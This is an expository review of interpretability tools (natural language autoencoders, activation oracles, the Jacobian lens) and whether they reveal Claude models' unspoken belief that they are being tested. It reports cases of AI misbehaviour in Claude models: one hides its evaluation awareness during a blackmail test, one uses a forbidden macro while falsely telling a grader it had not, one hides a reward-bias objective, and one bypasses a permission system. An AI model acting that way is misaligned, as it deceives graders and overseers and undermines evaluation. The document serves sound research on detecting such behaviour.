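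Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and the reconstruction $R(z)$ that the second model makes from the text $z$. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error, with training reinforcing the descriptions that lead to the most accurate reconstructions.

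The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the verbaliser to imitate summaries by another Claude model, which had read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to that style. The fluency of an NLA's explanations therefore comes from imitating Claude's summaries.

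Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can succeed at reconstruction by identifying an activation without correctly describing what it does. Suppose an explanation contains two claims: that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction. The second improves the score only if its wording makes the reconstruction more accurate, and a false claim with a similar effect would improve the score just as much.

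A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct activations well from summaries whose claims are mostly implausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained an NLA for a small model in the usual way, except that Claude filled the initial summaries with falsehoods. This NLA explained 68% of the variance in the activations, against 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as reconstruction improved. Both NLAs tended to quote the last word of the input correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

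False sentences can still carry information. In a text about a Korean dynasty, the verbaliser may name the wrong king, but the reconstructor can learn that this name indicates Korean history. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. However, a separate model that saw only the explanations picked the true continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

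Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details correct. But all these figures are for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript. Claims about what the model believes can't be checked this way, and there is no reason to assume they are more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes in the explanations and confirming any hypothesis by other means.

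### Asking questions and listing words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) learned from about a million examples. A researcher can ask an oracle about a specific property, but the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted scores by up to 10%.

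*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret, because the activation can still contain that concept, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no second model to write a description. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the model's final layer, at that position and all later ones, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

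$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, whether or not it says them in this conversation.

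In some of Anthropic's safety tests, the lens returned words including "fake" and "fictional". Its advantage over an NLA is that it has no describing model that could add a verb like "suspects" to these words. Its disadvantage is that a single word doesn't specify a full claim. "Fake" could mean that the whole situation is a test, that an email in it is a forgery, or that the story is invented, and only the first would be a belief about being evaluated.

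### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

One safety test checks whether Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model does not blackmail him, and it never mentions a test in its written reasoning. However, an NLA explanation of its activations reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

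Since nobody can observe the belief directly, the researchers changed things that should affect it and checked whether the NLA's readings changed too. They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the evaluations, compared with 4% in the Claude Code control. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned a test.

They then steered the model along a direction taken from prompts that stated it was being tested. In all six evaluations they tried, steering towards that direction raised the NLA's readings and steering away lowered them. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences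 were within the noise.

The percentages need careful reading. A transcript counted as aware if any one of 50 explanations did. If each explanation independently had a probability $q$ of being flagged, the proportion of flagged transcripts would be

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

The 26% that Anthropic reported for a coding benchmark would then require a $q$ of only about 0.6%, or one explanation in every 170. Real flags probably cluster, so this estimate is rough, but the 26% doesn't mean the model spent a quarter of its time suspecting a test. The measure can also miss suspicion, since in the blackmail test the model voiced it in more transcripts than the measure flagged, and explanations taken right next to an explicit mention of testing often showed no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings only to compare one condition with another.

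### Three explanations of the readings

The simplest alternative explanation is that the activations represent the text's resemblance to a test, rather than a belief that the model is being tested. Someone who picks up an exam paper in a bookshop recognises it as an exam without believing that they are sitting it. Representing a text's genre helps a language model predict the next word. The grader counted the explanation "Consistent with swebench task format" as showing awareness, although it describes the text's genre (SWE-bench is the coding benchmark) and not what the model takes its situation to be. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations themselves and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader applied their criterion reliably, but not that the criterion identifies belief.

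Another possibility is that the verbaliser supplies the vocabulary of belief. It is a language model trained on a great deal of text about people suspecting things, and it was first trained as a verbaliser to imitate guesses about what a model was thinking. It might therefore turn a representation of genre into a sentence about suspicion. This is compatible with the first explanation, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

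The third explanation, which Anthropic's wording suggests, is that the model believed it was being tested and that this belief affected its behavior.

All three manipulations fit the resemblance explanation about as well as they fit belief. Rewriting an exam question as a message from a chemist makes it both less like an exam and less likely to be one. The steering direction carries whatever distinguishes a prompt about testing from its control, including the topic. Šekrst and Geld seem right to conclude that the checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but do not test the verbaliser's description of that state. The checks were still worth doing, because the readings might not have changed at all.

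The student's homework question and the casual conversation with a grader, suggested earlier for the evaluation probe, would separate the two.

To test the verbaliser's contribution, researchers could repeat its initial training with summaries that describe only the text and never a model's thoughts, and see whether words like "suspects" come back. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports training a verbaliser on summaries in which Claude had professed a love of Carthage throughout. After 200 of 780 rounds of reconstruction training, only 0.6% of the explanations mentioned Carthage. Training evidently removes embellishments that don't help the reconstructor, so the belief vocabulary that survives may well help it. But it could help merely because "suspects a test" points to the same region of the activation space as "test".

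Šekrst and Geld propose a more direct check. Researchers would change one clause, for example from "the model suspects a test" to "the text is written like a test", and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions are nearly the same, the score is no evidence for the word "suspects". If they differ, researchers can use the difference to steer the model and see whether its behaviour changes as it should if the model lost its suspicion.

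Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's explanations and steered with the difference, and the model gave odd numbers more often than under random steering. They take this as evidence of a belief that comes before the choice. The result shows that the model's internal state influences its choice, but adding the edited content to the activations may be much like adding a line to the prompt that says even numbers lose points. In that case, the model would react to the new line whatever its original state was. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

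### Evidence from other models

Evidence that a state guides action would best support the belief explanation, and the J-lens study provides some. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated representations such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, the model sometimes behaved harmfully where it otherwise had not. A state that only labelled the genre, without affecting behaviour, would not explain this. However, the model might have behaved differently because it no longer treated the people in the scenario as fictional, which is not quite the same as no longer believing it was being tested. Ablating representations of unrelated but equally active words would show how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the network.

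In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use a certain programming convention more often in contexts that looked like evaluations. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being evaluated. The convention was still more common in the evaluation-like contexts, by 7 points in their main model and 65 in a smaller one, so something the models had not verbalized was influencing their code. The models could have recognized the kind of prompt that training had paired with the convention, which would not require any belief about being tested.

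The NLA's explanations also suggest that a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was concerned with graders. During training, the model was told to write a script without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a line to the script saying it had not. The NLA's explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. The behaviour itself is suspicious, which gives the readout support that it lacked in the evaluation-awareness case. But the readout also adds less here, because a reader of the script would probably have suspected deception without it.

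None of these studies has a record of when a model actually recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. Using the symbol as the label, they tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, and activation oracles, none of which recovered the label reliably. They did not test NLAs.

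It is unclear whether the symbol tracks evaluation or exam format. With no system prompt, the model put the symbol in 91% of its answers to a multiple-choice exam and in none of its answers to a set of harmful requests widely used in safety testing. That looks more like a response to exam format than to being evaluated. But telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the figure for the harmful requests from 5% to 94%, so the symbol doesn't depend on format alone. The tools' failure is discouraging either way, since both concepts are simple. However, Donnelly and colleagues built every tool on the original model, and further training may have changed how the model represents evaluation. The same problem complicated the results of truth probes on models trained to lie.

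### Do readouts help to predict behaviour?

A correct explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when circumstances change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on this principle, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). An AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users and edits the prompt to find out what causes it. For example, 26 of Gemma 3 27B's 30 explanations of a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)` misstated the range of numbers the function returns. The misleading parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 responses after the agent renamed them `a` and `b`.

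The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the shift was 15 points or less. A predictor, which was another AI model, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times per claim. The table gives the predictors' AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

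| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than it did reading the transcript alone. The same was true for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The result also held when the number of tool calls changed and after Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to find better prompts for using the tools.

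The tools' output affected the predictions. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 said more often that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The NLA's explanations usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. They explicitly stated the cause for three of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

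In one case, a plausible explanation from the NLA led to a wrong prediction. A user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed the default, the behaviour disappeared. The NLA's explanations at the point of the lookup were about generating examples of famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one. The predictor with the NLA relied on these explanations and got the answer wrong, while the one without it took the default into account and leaned towards the right answer.

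These results don't show that the readouts are false. Gemma may well have represented xQc as a famous streamer while copying the name from the prompt, in which case the NLA's readout was true but didn't help predict the effect of the edit. A tool could identify many real beliefs and still do badly on this test if those beliefs were obvious from the transcript or didn't affect the behaviour. The predictors also weren't allowed to intervene on the model, which is how researchers would normally follow up a readout. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories, while Anthropic uses these tools mainly on more sophisticated conduct, which Karvonen and colleagues think may have clearer internal representations.

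They also point out that Anthropic's published assessments of its models tend to make claims about belief, such as that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. Such a claim is worded as a description of the model's state, but it reassures people only because it suggests that the belief affected what the model did, and that the model would have held back if it had thought the bypass illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues regard tools that read activations as providing only suggestive evidence for causal claims like this.

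### A lovely explanation from a fluent writer

In Lipton's terms, "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated" is a lovely explanation. It is easy to understand, and it would make sense of good behaviour in tests that the model never mentions. But loveliness can be a guide to likeliness only if lovely explanations are harder to come by when they are false, as they are when a hypothesis must account for a hospital's death records or the spectrum of a star. An NLA produces fluent, sensible explanations for almost any activation, because its designers trained it to write that way. If $F$ is the fact that a readout is fluent and makes sense of the behaviour, then

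$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{readout true})}{P(F \mid \text{readout false})} \approx 1$$

and $F$ should hardly change anyone's opinion. The false-summary experiment pulls the two apart in practice, since it produced an NLA that reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one while nearly everything it wrote was wrong.

A readout's content can be better evidence than its fluency, particularly when the content leads to a discovery. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. This was an impressive success, but it may not have required reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others from the NLA study to two older Claude models,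 without giving the causes. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause at least 60% of the time.

An explanation is more convincing when it contains a detail that nobody would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied an NLA to a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that, like the model in the earlier audit, had a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. This variant had learned about the biases from invented documents that attributed them to an Oxford study. Some of the explanations named the study, and auditing agents using the NLA found the root of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. Fluency alone would not produce that name. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it had learned from the same documents and could have supplied the name from its own weights. Giving it activations from a model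 that had not been trained on the documents would help to settle this. If the explanations still named the Oxford study, the verbaliser would be supplying the name from its own weights.
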